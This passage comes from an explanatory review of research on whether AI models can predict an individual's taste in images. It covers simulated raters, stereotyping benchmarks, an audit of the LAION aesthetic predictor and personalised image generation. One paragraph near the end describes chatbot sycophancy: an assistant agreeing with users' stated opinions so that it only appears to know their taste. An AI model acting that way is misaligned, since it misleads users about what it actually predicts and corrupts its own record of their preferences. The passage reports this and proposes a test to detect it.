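Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad next wrote a short card for each rater from the dataset's records. One card describes a woman aged 22 to 25 with a university education who is competent in art and a beginner in photography, and lists her five personality scores. The researchers gave the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct an image and a card and told it to judge the image as that person would. It answered once for every human rating, about 280,000 times in total. In a second run, they gave it no card and asked how a typical viewer would judge the image.

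The model used the rating scale very differently from people. Its most common score made up between 34% and 56% of its answers, compared with 5% to 30% for human raters. On about half of the photographs, every simulated rater gave the same score. The researchers therefore calibrated the model's answers, using half of the images to learn which human rating corresponds to each model score and applying the result to the other half. They required that a higher model score never correspond to a lower human rating.

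The table shows the mean absolute error in predicting each image's average rating, with all scales running from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Same prediction for every image | With cards, uncalibrated | With cards, calibrated | Without cards, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| EVA | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| LAPIS | 0.105 | 0.161 | 0.073 | 0.079 |

Before calibration, the simulated raters were less accurate than a program that ignores the image. Calibration, which needs human ratings, accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On photographs, the calibrated model was slightly more accurate without the cards. Without a card it gives nearly the same answer every time, so a single calibrated answer was enough to beat a panel of 26 to 34 simulated people. The differences are small, though. The 0.006 difference on PARA is about 0.025 points on the five-point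 scale.

The cards did help on paintings, but the two prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt with cards told the model that some people love abstract art and others only like figurative art, while the prompt without cards said only that tastes differ widely. The detail about abstract and figurative art may have helped as much as the cards did.

The errors on individual ratings matter more for personalisation, and the cards describing the rater made almost no difference to them. The errors were 0.126 with cards and 0.122 without on PARA, 0.156 and 0.155 on EVA, and 0.212 and 0.216 on LAPIS.

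The researchers also tested the model on 898 pairs of AI-generated images that people from many countries had voted on. The cards gave only the voter's country or language. The majority of the simulated votes matched the human majority on 65.9% of pairs, compared with 60.0% for always choosing the image from the more popular generator. When the researchers simulated only half of the voters and compared the result with the other half's actual votes, the advantage almost disappeared, at 61.9% against 61.5%. They didn't run the model without cards on these pairs.

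### Predicting differences between groups

A simulated audience could still be useful if it captured how groups differ. For example, it could help a museum choose posters for young visitors. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad divided each image's raters into groups by age, experience or nationality and measured the gaps between the groups' average ratings. They then correlated these gaps with the ones the model predicted.

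They split the raters in two and compared the model's predictions for one half with the real gaps in the other. Otherwise the model could score well by matching a few people by chance, since the same people appear repeatedly, each having rated many images. For nationality on LAPIS, the correlation was 0.121 when they scored the model on the raters whose cards it had seen, and 0.021 on the other half.

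| Groups compared | Correlation of predicted and real gaps | Estimated best possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LAPIS, interest in art | 0.229 | 0.262 |
| LAPIS, nationality | 0.021 | 0.231 |
| PARA, photography experience | 0.034 | 0.195 |
| PARA, age | 0.000 | 0.244 |
| EVA, age | −0.033 | 0.433 |
| EVA, photography experience | −0.126 | – |

The best possible correlations are low because each group often has only a few raters per image, so the real gaps are very noisy.

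The model did well only for interest in art. People with a strong interest in art rate paintings higher in general, and the model predicted that. When the researchers subtracted the average gap between each pair of groups, leaving only the differences that vary from painting to painting, the correlation fell to 0.032. The real gaps on LAPIS are nearly the same for every painting, so there was little else to predict.

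On EVA, the model predicted gaps in the wrong direction. Raters aged 21 to 25 gave lower scores than younger and older raters, and amateur photographers gave lower scores than beginners and professionals. The model's scores simply rose with age and experience. The prompt's instruction to let these attributes shape how critical or generous the person is may have encouraged this pattern. A table of group gaps measured on other raters and images did much better than the model on EVA, and it matched or beat the model on seven of the eight attributes tested.

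The comments that the model wrote with its ratings were more convincing than the ratings. A simple classifier could partly tell from the words of a comment alone which kind of rater the model was simulating. On EVA, it scored 0.70 for photography experience, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the model wrote differently for amateurs and professionals, but it got the difference between their ratings backwards. An app that explains its choices in the voice of a simulated user could therefore seem to predict the user's taste well even when its predictions are wrong.

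The researchers also tried the simulated audience as a critic for an image editor. Ten simulated people each asked for one change to a photograph, the model combined their requests, and the program kept an edit only if an automatic aesthetic scorer rated it higher. Over 100 photographs, this raised the score by an average of 0.170, compared with 0.164 for repeating a fixed request to improve the image and 0.187 for a list of eight generic requests. The simulated people had different profiles but often asked for the same change. For one edited photograph of a cat, all ten asked the editor to remove the cat's green eyes. No human judged the edits, so the results show only how the automatic scorer rated them.

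These results come from one fairly small model with 7 billion parameters. It also always gave its most likely answer, because its default settings overrode the researchers' request for some randomness. Suppose a card raised the probability of a 7 from 10% to 40% while a 6 remained slightly more likely. The model would still answer 6, and the experiment would show no effect from the card. Larger models, or the same model with its probabilities recorded, might make better use of the profiles.

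### Larger models and fuller profiles

Hayashi and colleagues tested three much stronger commercial models: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.0 Flash from Google. The prompts described each XPASS-Vis rater with the same profile that MIR and ICI had used, and the models had to predict that person's rating of each image as a whole number from 1 to 7.

| Spearman correlation per person | Art | Fashion | Landscape | Mean |
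|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with profile | 0.321 | 0.211 | 0.293 | 0.275 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with profile | 0.327 | 0.142 | 0.275 | 0.248 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with profile | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.270 | 0.238 |
| NIMA, trained, without profile | 0.468 | 0.337 | 0.467 | 0.424 |

NIMA predicts the same rating of an image for everyone, but it learned from the ratings of other people in the same study. The language models were given no ratings, so they lacked information on what these raters like and how they use the scale. Hayashi and colleagues also caution that they used one prompt without examples and didn't try to improve it, so a better prompt might improve the models' predictions.

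The comparison with NIMA doesn't show whether the profiles helped, because the researchers didn't have the models predict individual ratings without a profile. They did have the same models predict how roughly 13 ordinary people would rate each image. Those predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.572, 0.591 and 0.565, while NIMA's correlated at 0.706.

We can estimate from the reliabilities of the ratings how well these predictions would have matched individual people. The estimate is about 0.30 for each of the three models, slightly higher than they achieved with profiles. It is a cautious estimate, since the same calculation gives 0.37 for NIMA, which actually reached 0.424. Part of the difference between the three models and NIMA may come from the form of their answers. The three models gave whole numbers from 1 to 7, which leave many images tied, while NIMA predicts a spread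 of ratings, which gives a finer average. There is no sign that the profiles improved the predictions.

### Groups can differ while their members remain unpredictable

Other research suggests that personal attributes do matter. Chen and colleagues trained and tested models on different demographic groups from PARA and LAPIS, and performance varied significantly, even for average ratings. They concluded that education is the main source of differences in taste, followed by experience with photography and art. They found larger individual differences for artworks than photographs.

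This is a different question from whether education predicts a person's ratings. The regressions on PARA and LAPIS included education, but the best single items were age and interest in art, and neither explained more than 1.8% of the variance in people's departures. Performance can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to taste, since small groups have noisier averages and careless raters are hard for any model to predict.

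A real difference between groups can also be too small to help predict an individual's taste. Suppose that half of the LAPIS raters have a strong interest in art and half don't, and that this explains 1.8% of the variance in departures. The groups' averages would then differ by 0.27 standard deviations. With several hundred people in each group, researchers would easily notice the difference, because individual departures mostly cancel out in the averages. But if we compared one departure from one random person in each group, the art lover's would be higher only about 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

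Some of the improvement that Chen and colleagues got from profiles may also come from the model recognising individual raters, since the test raters had appeared in training. A new user's profile comes with no ratings, and Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad found that profiles did not help predict how new raters differ from the crowd. Higashi's estimates of people's taste, which come from their ratings, did not encode their demographics either.

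Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Profile-aware Multimodal LLM*, tried to make better use of profiles by training a model, P-MLLM. It keeps a language model's parameters fixed and adds trained modules that feed it information about the picture while it processes the profile. The information it uses from the picture can therefore depend on the person. For example, it could learn to use more information about brushwork for someone who knows a lot about art. The regressions couldn't test this kind of interaction between person and picture.

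Wang and colleagues report competitive results for people who haven't rated any images. According to an online list of benchmark results, their model reached a Spearman correlation of 0.557 on PARA and 0.413 on LAPIS. Jadhav and colleagues' generic model reached 0.640 and 0.421 without using a profile or any of the person's ratings. The comparison is rough because the tests used different raters and images, but it gives little reason to think the profiles helped much.

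P-MLLM also remains effective when the profiles are coarse. A few facts about a person may be enough to predict their taste, which would be useful to an app that knows little about its users. Alternatively, the model may get most of its accuracy from the picture and hardly use the profile. Giving each person someone else's profile would distinguish these explanations. If the predictions stayed equally accurate, that would mean the profiles were not helping.

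### Stereotypes

A profile can change a model's predictions a lot without making them more accurate. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 19 vision-language models changed their judgements of pictures when the prompt gave the viewer's age, gender or education. The models rated technical quality and overall appeal as positive, normal or negative, and chose which of eight emotions, such as awe, sadness or fear, a picture would produce.

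Their main measure of stereotyping compares the answers for each identity with the answers for its whole category:

$$\mathrm{IFD} = \frac{1}{n_\Phi\, n_O}\sum_{k}\sum_{G}\sum_{g \in G}\left|p_{g,k} - p_{G,k}\right|.$$

Here $p_{g,k}$ is how often the model gives answer $k$ for identity $g$, such as "female", and $p_{G,k}$ is how often it gives that answer across the category $G$, such as gender. There are $n_\Phi$ categories and $n_O$ possible answers. Suppose a model predicts fear for 12% of photographs when the viewer is a woman and for 8% when the viewer is a man. The category average is 10%, so for gender, the answer "fear" adds 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 to the sum.

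Most of the models changed their answers noticeably, especially about emotions, where gender had a strong effect. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, predicted fear more often for women, younger people and people with less education. We can't tell from this whether people in these groups actually reported more fear.

The measure treats any difference between groups as bias. If men and women respond differently to some photographs, a model that predicts this correctly will score above zero. A model that ignores the profile will score zero, the best possible score, although it can't personalise anything.

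Li and colleagues therefore also compared the models' answers with those of real PARA raters from each group. When the prompt gave no information about the viewer, the answers about quality and appeal were often closest to those of women aged 22 to 25 with a university education. The answers about emotions were closest to women's, but moved closer to men's when the prompt stated the viewer's gender. The alignment scores subtract the average similarity across all groups in a category, so they show which group the model resembles most but don't measure how accurately it predicts that group.

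Smaller models showed more stereotyping. In the InternVL2.5 family, the stereotyping measure fell steadily as the models grew from 1 billion to 38 billion parameters. Larger models also matched human preferences better overall. This may be because they understand groups better, but a large model that ignored the profile and judged the picture well would also produce both results.

A wrong stereotype affects every user with the same profile. If a model predicts that young women find dark photographs frightening, it will hide those photographs from a 23-year-old woman who loves them. Her ratings can correct this mistake, but a longer profile may only reinforce it.

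### Interviews

An interview can collect what a short profile leaves out. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that language models reproduce a person's answers more accurately when they work from an interview with that person than when they work from a demographic description. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad, who cite this finding, suggest that interviews might also improve simulated judges of pictures, but they didn't test this.

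In an interview, people can describe their taste directly. Someone might mention that crowded pictures make them uncomfortable or that they collect photographs of lighthouses. Such answers could reveal differences in taste between two people of the same age, gender and education, which demographic details can't. But people may describe their taste inaccurately, or leave out what matters most to them when they look at a picture.

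Abe and colleagues' interviews added little to predictions that already used 255 ratings per person, and most versions of their system did worse when the interviews were included. Interviews might still help predict the taste of a new user who has no ratings. To find out, researchers would have to predict people's ratings from their interviews alone, then compare the results with predictions made without an interview and predictions made from someone else's interview.

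Answering 35 questions in writing probably takes longer than rating a few dozen photographs. To find out whether the interview is worth the user's time, researchers should compare its predictions with predictions from the ratings the same person could have given in that time.

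## What a model must show before it can claim to know a user's taste

Companies now promise that their music services, image generators and chatbots know what users like, but some of these promises are much stronger than others.

Spotify's *Meet Studio* advertises an app that "understands your taste" from your listening history and "knows why you'd like it" when it recommends something. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* is more careful. It describes the Taste Profile, which listeners can inspect and correct, as the company's interpretation of their taste. Midjourney's *V7 Alpha* told users that about five minutes of setup would help its image generator interpret "what you find beautiful". In *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*, Google product manager Sharon (2026) wrote that Gemini's images can reflect a user's taste and lifestyle, inferred from connected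 Google apps.

OpenAI wrote in *Dreaming* that memory helps ChatGPT learn users' preferences. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figures for "preference adherence", which rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas and should get vegetarian dishes. This is useful to measure, but the user has already supplied the answer, while predicting taste means predicting a judgement the user hasn't made yet.

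Spotify and Midjourney don't report in these announcements how often their software predicts a person's choices correctly. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, users need 40 ratings to start a profile, it should be fairly stable by 200, and 2,000 will still improve it. Stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a profile that reproduced the average taste would also be very stable.

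### Five claims, from weak to strong

"This system knows your taste" can mean at least five things:

1. It predicts your ratings of new pictures.
2. It predicts them better than other people's average does, even after adjusting that average for how generously you rate.
3. It still does so for kinds of picture you have never rated.
4. It still does so weeks later.
5. The reasons it gives you are the ones that drive its predictions.

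A researcher can easily test whether a model predicts someone's ratings at all by hiding some of the ratings and checking whether the model puts those pictures in the right order. Even generic models, which have no data about the person, pass this test.

To show that a model beats the average, a researcher has to avoid pooled correlations and test pictures that also appear in the training data. If the researcher compares absolute errors, they must first add the person's offset to the average. Replacing the person's ratings with a stranger's should also make the predictions worse, as it did for Undertone even on photographs. So there is good evidence that models can learn private taste, although they learn little of it for photographs.

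The evidence is much weaker for new kinds of image. In the XPASS-Vis transfer tests, a generic model trained on the kind of image being tested did much better than any personalised model trained on another kind. So if someone has rated only paintings, a good generic model of photographs predicts their taste in photographs better than a model personalised to their painting ratings.

Very few studies have tested whether predictions of a person's taste still hold weeks later. The Tokyo researchers collected second ratings after more than two weeks, but used them only as a baseline to compare with their system. Testing the system's predictions against those ratings would show how much of what it learned still held. Much of it should, because people's ratings of the same images weeks apart are fairly highly correlated.

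The reasons given for a prediction are the hardest part to check, because a plausible reason is easy to write. If an app recommends a picture for its muted colours, a researcher can brighten them and see whether the predicted rating falls. Fluent reasons can also come with wrong predictions, as the simulated raters' comments did.

Chatbots have a related problem showing users what they remember. OpenAI tells users on a help page that the memory summary may not include every detail or source that memory can draw on. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes a newer control that shows some of the context behind a personalised answer. A partial list is better than none, but it might omit the item that mattered most.

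A model can give accurate reasons if its builders restrict it to features that people can name. Ryu and Yanaka's formula, for example, uses 11 attributes, and its weights are the reasons. With 100 ratings per person, the restriction reduced accuracy a little on photographs but a lot on paintings. Even accurate reasons explain only the model's prediction, and the person may like the picture for some other reason.

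### Testing an invented app

Suppose a company sells an app called Easel that recommends paintings. Each of 300 users rates 100 paintings from 1 to 5. The company announces that Easel knows its users' taste because its errors are 19% smaller than those from predicting the average rating. Researchers test it on 50 new paintings per user and get these results.

| Test | Easel | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
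| Correlation with each user's ratings of new paintings | 0.52 | 0.44 for other people's average |
| The same, after giving Easel a stranger's ratings | 0.43 | 0.52 with the user's own |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 0.65 | 0.80 for the average, 0.68 for the average plus offset |
| Correlation for photographs, which the users had never rated | 0.41 | 0.46 for the average |
| Correlation for new paintings six weeks later | 0.47 | 0.44 for the average |
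| Fall in the predicted rating after an edit removes the stated reason | 0.05 points | 0.60 points after an edit removes the human figures |

Easel's 19% reduction in error is correct but misleading, because adding each user's offset to the average already cuts the error by 15%. An offset is the same for every painting, so it can't show which ones a user likes. The rank correlations are better evidence. Easel orders new paintings better than the average does, and this advantage disappears when it learns from another user's ratings instead, so it has learned some private taste.

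The taste Easel learned is narrower and less durable than the announcement implies. On photographs, the average rating predicts a user's ratings better than Easel does. On paintings, Easel's advantage over the average shrank from 0.08 to 0.03 in six weeks. Noisier ratings can't explain this, because they would also have lowered the average's correlation, which did not fall. Some of what Easel learned was probably users' moods or habits in the first session.

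Easel's explanations don't match what its predictions depend on. They attribute a user's predicted liking for certain paintings to muted colours, but brightening the colours barely changes the predictions, while painting out the people changes them a lot.

The company also can't promise any one user that Easel works for them. With 50 test paintings, chance alone typically moves a correlation of this size by about 0.1, which is more than Easel's advantage. The results support only the claim that Easel predicts its users' ratings of paintings somewhat better than the average does, at least for a few weeks.

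### An average taste that passes for quality

The tests compare a model with the average rating, so it matters whose ratings are averaged. Many image generators have a built-in taste before any user rates anything. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited one of the main sources of that taste, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor.

LAION, a non-profit that collects open datasets, built an aesthetic predictor that takes CLIP's numerical description of an image and outputs a score from 1 to 10. LAION used it to pick about 1.2 billion images from a much larger collection, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on them. Researchers also use the predictor to grade generated images, often treating a score above 6.5 as high quality.

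Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. Of these, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. On 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art, the predictor gave higher scores to realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits. It gave 6.5 or higher to 208 of the 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, and to one of the 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher.

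In LAION's collection, images were more likely than chance to pass the 6.5 threshold if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

Some of the museum results may have little to do with taste in art. The predictor learned mostly from contest photographs, so it may give a low score to a museum's plain record shot of a pot or a helmet even when the object is beautiful. The audit also didn't ask people to rate the works. Many people prefer realistic paintings, as the LAPIS raters did overall, but 28% of those raters leaned towards abstract art. A filter like this one removes much of what that group likes without their input.

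About 60% of the training images came from AVA, with scores from contest votes. Another 34% were early AI-generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6% were logos and similar images rated by 18 LAION volunteers. The typical image in the last two sets had only one rating, so individual taste and noise did not average out. Schuhmann chose the final design by looking at the results, and said he weighted the three datasets by his "subjective taste".

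The predictor isn't even a good model of a typical viewer today. Maerten and colleagues found that its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with people's average ratings of recent AI-generated images, compared with 0.51 for HPSv3, a newer generic model.

Taylor and colleagues argue that developers should use measures that describe a picture rather than seek a better universal score. They suggest that this predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. Calling it a photorealism measure would make its scores much harder to mistake for quality or for a user's own preference.

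### Images made for one person

Generating images to suit one person is a harder test of a model of their taste than ranking existing images, because the generator can exploit any mistake in the model. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) built a model for this purpose in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* and asked the people whose taste it predicted to judge the images.

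They first collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 200 people took part, and 15 rated each image. The researchers then trained a predictor on these ratings together with those from PARA and LAPIS. The predictor receives the image, the prompt, a profile of the rater and, for people in the training data, a list of numbers learned for that rater. It needs 15 ratings from a new person to find the five most similar earlier raters and blend their numbers.

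To tune an image for one user, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, changing details such as lighting and composition but keeping the subject. The image generator made an image from each variation, and the predictor scored the images for that user. The prompt with the best score became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds.

Six people whose ratings were in the training data then made 7,650 comparisons between pairs of images made from 18 prompts, without knowing how each image had been made. Maerten and colleagues turned their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The last column below converts the scores into the share of comparisons that each kind of image should win against an untuned one.

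| Image tuned to | Elo score | Expected wins against an untuned image |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Nothing (untuned) | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3, a generic model | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, another generic model | 922 | 37% |

Tuning an image to a stranger's taste accounted for 22 of the 49 points. Those 22 points reflect what the predictor learned about people's general taste, and only the other 27 depend on whose taste it was. In a direct comparison, an image made for the judge should beat one made for someone else about 54% of the time. This is real evidence of personal taste from a study with the right control, but the effect is small and is based on six people.

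Optimizing images for the two generic models' scores gave worse results than no optimization. Maerten and colleagues describe the images as oversaturated, with a generic "AI look". A score can rank ordinary pictures fairly well and still be a bad target for optimization, because the search finds unusual pictures that the score overrates.

The results for new users are less convincing. For 27 people who weren't in the training data, the predictor's correlation was 0.451, compared with 0.402 for HPSv3. Maerten and colleagues credit this lead to modelling individual preferences. But when they removed the personal numbers from the model, its average correlation for new users across the three datasets rose from 0.498 to 0.532, so the personal numbers blended for new users were making predictions worse. The lead could easily come from having trained on the same crowd and the same kind of image.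 The 0.451 is also the best result from several settings on the test data. With the same five neighbours but five or ten ratings per new user instead of 15, the correlation was 0.383 or 0.388, below HPSv3.

The same difference appears in pairs of images that people rank in opposite orders. Any single ranking for everyone is right on half of these pairs. The predictor was right on about 61% of them for people it had trained on and 55% for new people.

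*Zero-shot Image Personalization From Personas* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to personalize images without ratings. Its system, ZIPP, gives a language model a written description of a person and asks it to rewrite the prompt as that person would. For example, given a description of a historian from Florence and a prompt about a wooden table with an open book, the model adds weathered materials and muted tones. The researchers wrote many of the descriptions from people's public Reddit posts.

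The human test of ZIPP used 50 people recruited at a large institution, with descriptions based on their demographics, professions and hobbies. For 20 prompts, participants chose the image in each pair that better matched their preferences. ZIPP's images won 79% of the time against generic ones, and 56%, 58% and 65% of the time against three rival methods that learn from a person's earlier prompts or feedback.

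The 79% is impressive, but the study as described has no images made from a stranger's description for comparison. In Maerten and colleagues' study, almost half of the gain remained when they used the wrong person's taste. Rewritten prompts also tend to be more detailed than the originals, and people may prefer the richer images regardless of whose taste the prompt describes. The 56% preference over the closest rival is uncertain too, because it is just within the range expected by chance if the 1,000 judgements that Harini and colleagues report were split equally among the four comparisons.

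Midjourney users could run the missing control themselves. Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that a user can apply another person's profile by typing its code, so two friends could generate images with both profiles, shuffle them and each pick blind. If people choose images from their own profile 54% of the time, it takes more than a thousand comparisons to detect that preference reliably.

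### What an assistant should tell the user

An assistant that recommends pictures should distinguish "most people like this" from "you will like this". The first helps someone choosing a portrait for a job application, who needs to know what strangers will think of it, and the second helps someone choosing a poster for their bedroom. When the assistant has ten ratings of photographs from a user, its prediction for that user is almost entirely the average across people, and the assistant should say so. Ten ratings of paintings justify a more personal prediction.

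The assistant should also state its confidence in terms a user can check. On pairs where people disagree, a model that knows the user well is right about six times in ten, so an honest recommendation would be something like "most people prefer the first picture, and from your ratings I'd guess you prefer the second, but it's close". The assistant could keep a record of how often such guesses are right, and it should stop saying "probably" if the guesses it describes that way are right only half the time.

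Asking a user to compare pictures is a good way for a model to become more confident about their taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) combines several automatic image scores and uses a few of a person's paired choices to learn how much each score should count for them. On 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, this method predicted choices better than any single score did. This is weak evidence that the method learned individual taste, because one mixture of scores for everyone might also beat any single score.

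The assistant learns most from pairs of pictures where its remaining guesses about the user's taste predict opposite choices. If it is 95% sure which picture the user will choose, the answer carries on average only about 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when each picture has a 50% chance. A 50% chance isn't enough, though, because the user may not care which picture wins. The pictures should also differ only in what is being tested. If someone prefers a photograph of a beach to an abstract painting, the reason could be the subject, the colours or the medium, but a choice between two versions of the same beach in different light is easy to interpret.

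People may not enjoy comparing images to build a taste profile. Midjourney first built profiles from one-to-one comparisons, but later replaced the comparisons with a scrolling list from which users pick images they like. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* explains that this was partly to spare users the anxiety of choosing. The company also expects the list to be more accurate, but gives no figures.

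A model can appear to know a user's taste just by agreeing with them. Chatbots tend to agree with opinions users have already stated, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose someone shows an assistant 100 of their photographs, says which ones they love, and asks for its opinion. An assistant that agrees every time will appear to share their taste perfectly, although it has predicted nothing. A researcher can test the assistant by recording its prediction for each photograph before the person gives an opinion. If those predictions match the person's opinions no better than the average rating does, the assistant has not shown that it knows their individual taste.

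This kind of agreement can also spoil the data. If the assistant praises a picture and the user politely agrees, the assistant may record that as the user's preference, and its next prediction will rest partly on its own earlier praise.

A user who asks whether a photograph is good may want a second opinion, and a prediction that they will like it doesn't provide one. The assistant can say, for example, that it expects them to love the picture but most other people to find it too dark.

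### Small gains in long lists

A gain of 0.03 or 0.04 in correlation sounds too small to matter, and for choosing between two photographs it is. It matters more when software picks a few images out of thousands. If predictions and ratings both follow a bell curve, the pictures that a model selects will lie above the person's average rating by

$$\rho \cdot i$$

standard deviations, where $\rho$ is the model's correlation with the person's ratings and $i$ depends only on how selective the choice is. Keeping the better half of a collection gives $i = 0.80$. Keeping the top 10 out of 10,000 gives $i = 3.37$, so any gain in correlation counts about four times as much.

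The table applies this to Undertone's correlations at 0 and 100 ratings per person. A favourite here is a picture the person would put in their own top 5%.

| Top 10 of 10,000 | Correlation | Standard deviations above the person's average | Expected favourites among the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, generic | 0.640 | 2.16 | 7.4 |
| Photographs, with 100 ratings | 0.676 | 2.28 | 8.0 |
| Paintings, generic | 0.421 | 1.42 | 4.0 |
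| Paintings, with 100 ratings | 0.627 | 2.11 | 7.2 |

Personalisation nearly doubles the number of favourites for paintings. For photographs, it adds about one favourite for every 17 pictures shown, which a daily user might eventually notice. Personalisation could be worthwhile for an app with millions of users, especially if they already rate pictures while using it.

The calculation assumes that a model is as accurate for the best pictures as for the rest. But the best pictures have nearly equal average ratings, so a generic model may rank them badly. Personalisation would then add more than the table shows. The Tokyo system's larger gain on photographs that people rated 5 is weak evidence for this.

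A small average improvement in rankings can be a good reason for a company to use a model, but it doesn't justify telling users that the model knows their taste.

### Does a taste model narrow what people see?

If a model learns that someone likes misty forests and then shows them only misty forests, they can rate only those pictures. Their ratings make the model more confident in that preference, and the person may eventually see a much narrower range of images than they would have enjoyed.

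Personalised generators can match the range of images a user wants slightly worse than generic ones do. Harini and colleagues measured this with CMMD, which uses CLIP embeddings to compare a method's images, as a set, with the set the user wants. Lower scores are better. ViPer, which works out a person's preferred style from their comments and applies it to every prompt, scored 0.55, while a language model that rewrote prompts without knowing anything about the user scored 0.49. One style may not suit every prompt, since someone who likes muted portraits may want bright street scenes.

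Other methods did much better. One that retrieves a user's earlier prompts scored 0.25, and ZIPP scored 0.16 when given a description of the person and five examples of their prompts. Harini and colleagues credit the descriptions with preserving variety, but ZIPP scored 0.42 with the description alone, so most of the improvement came from the examples. Narrowing seems to depend on whether a method stores one style per person or keeps several varied examples.

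Relying on average ratings also narrows the range of images people see. A generator trained on images with high LAION scores has learned from little abstract art, and when Maerten and colleagues tuned images to generic scores, the images drifted towards the same glossy look for everyone. A personal model can give someone with uncommon taste a wider choice.

These comparisons between sets of images don't show how using such a system for a year would affect someone, and the evidence on repeated exposure is too mixed to say whether seeing more misty forests would make that person like them more or tire of them. To settle this, a trial could give some users personalised rankings and others generic ones for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same varied set of pictures. If the first group's ratings had become less varied, the worry would be justified.

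Taste profiles also go wrong because people choose things for reasons other than taste. Spotify found that children's songs and white noise for sleeping were skewing some listeners' recommendations, and now lets people exclude tracks and playlists from their Taste Profile. An image app could do the same for pictures someone saved for work.

An app can reduce the risk by reserving a few places in each list, perhaps one in ten, for pictures whose ratings its model cannot predict confidently. The user will dislike some of them, but those ratings are more informative than a rating of another misty forest, and without such ratings the model cannot learn that the user also likes deserts.
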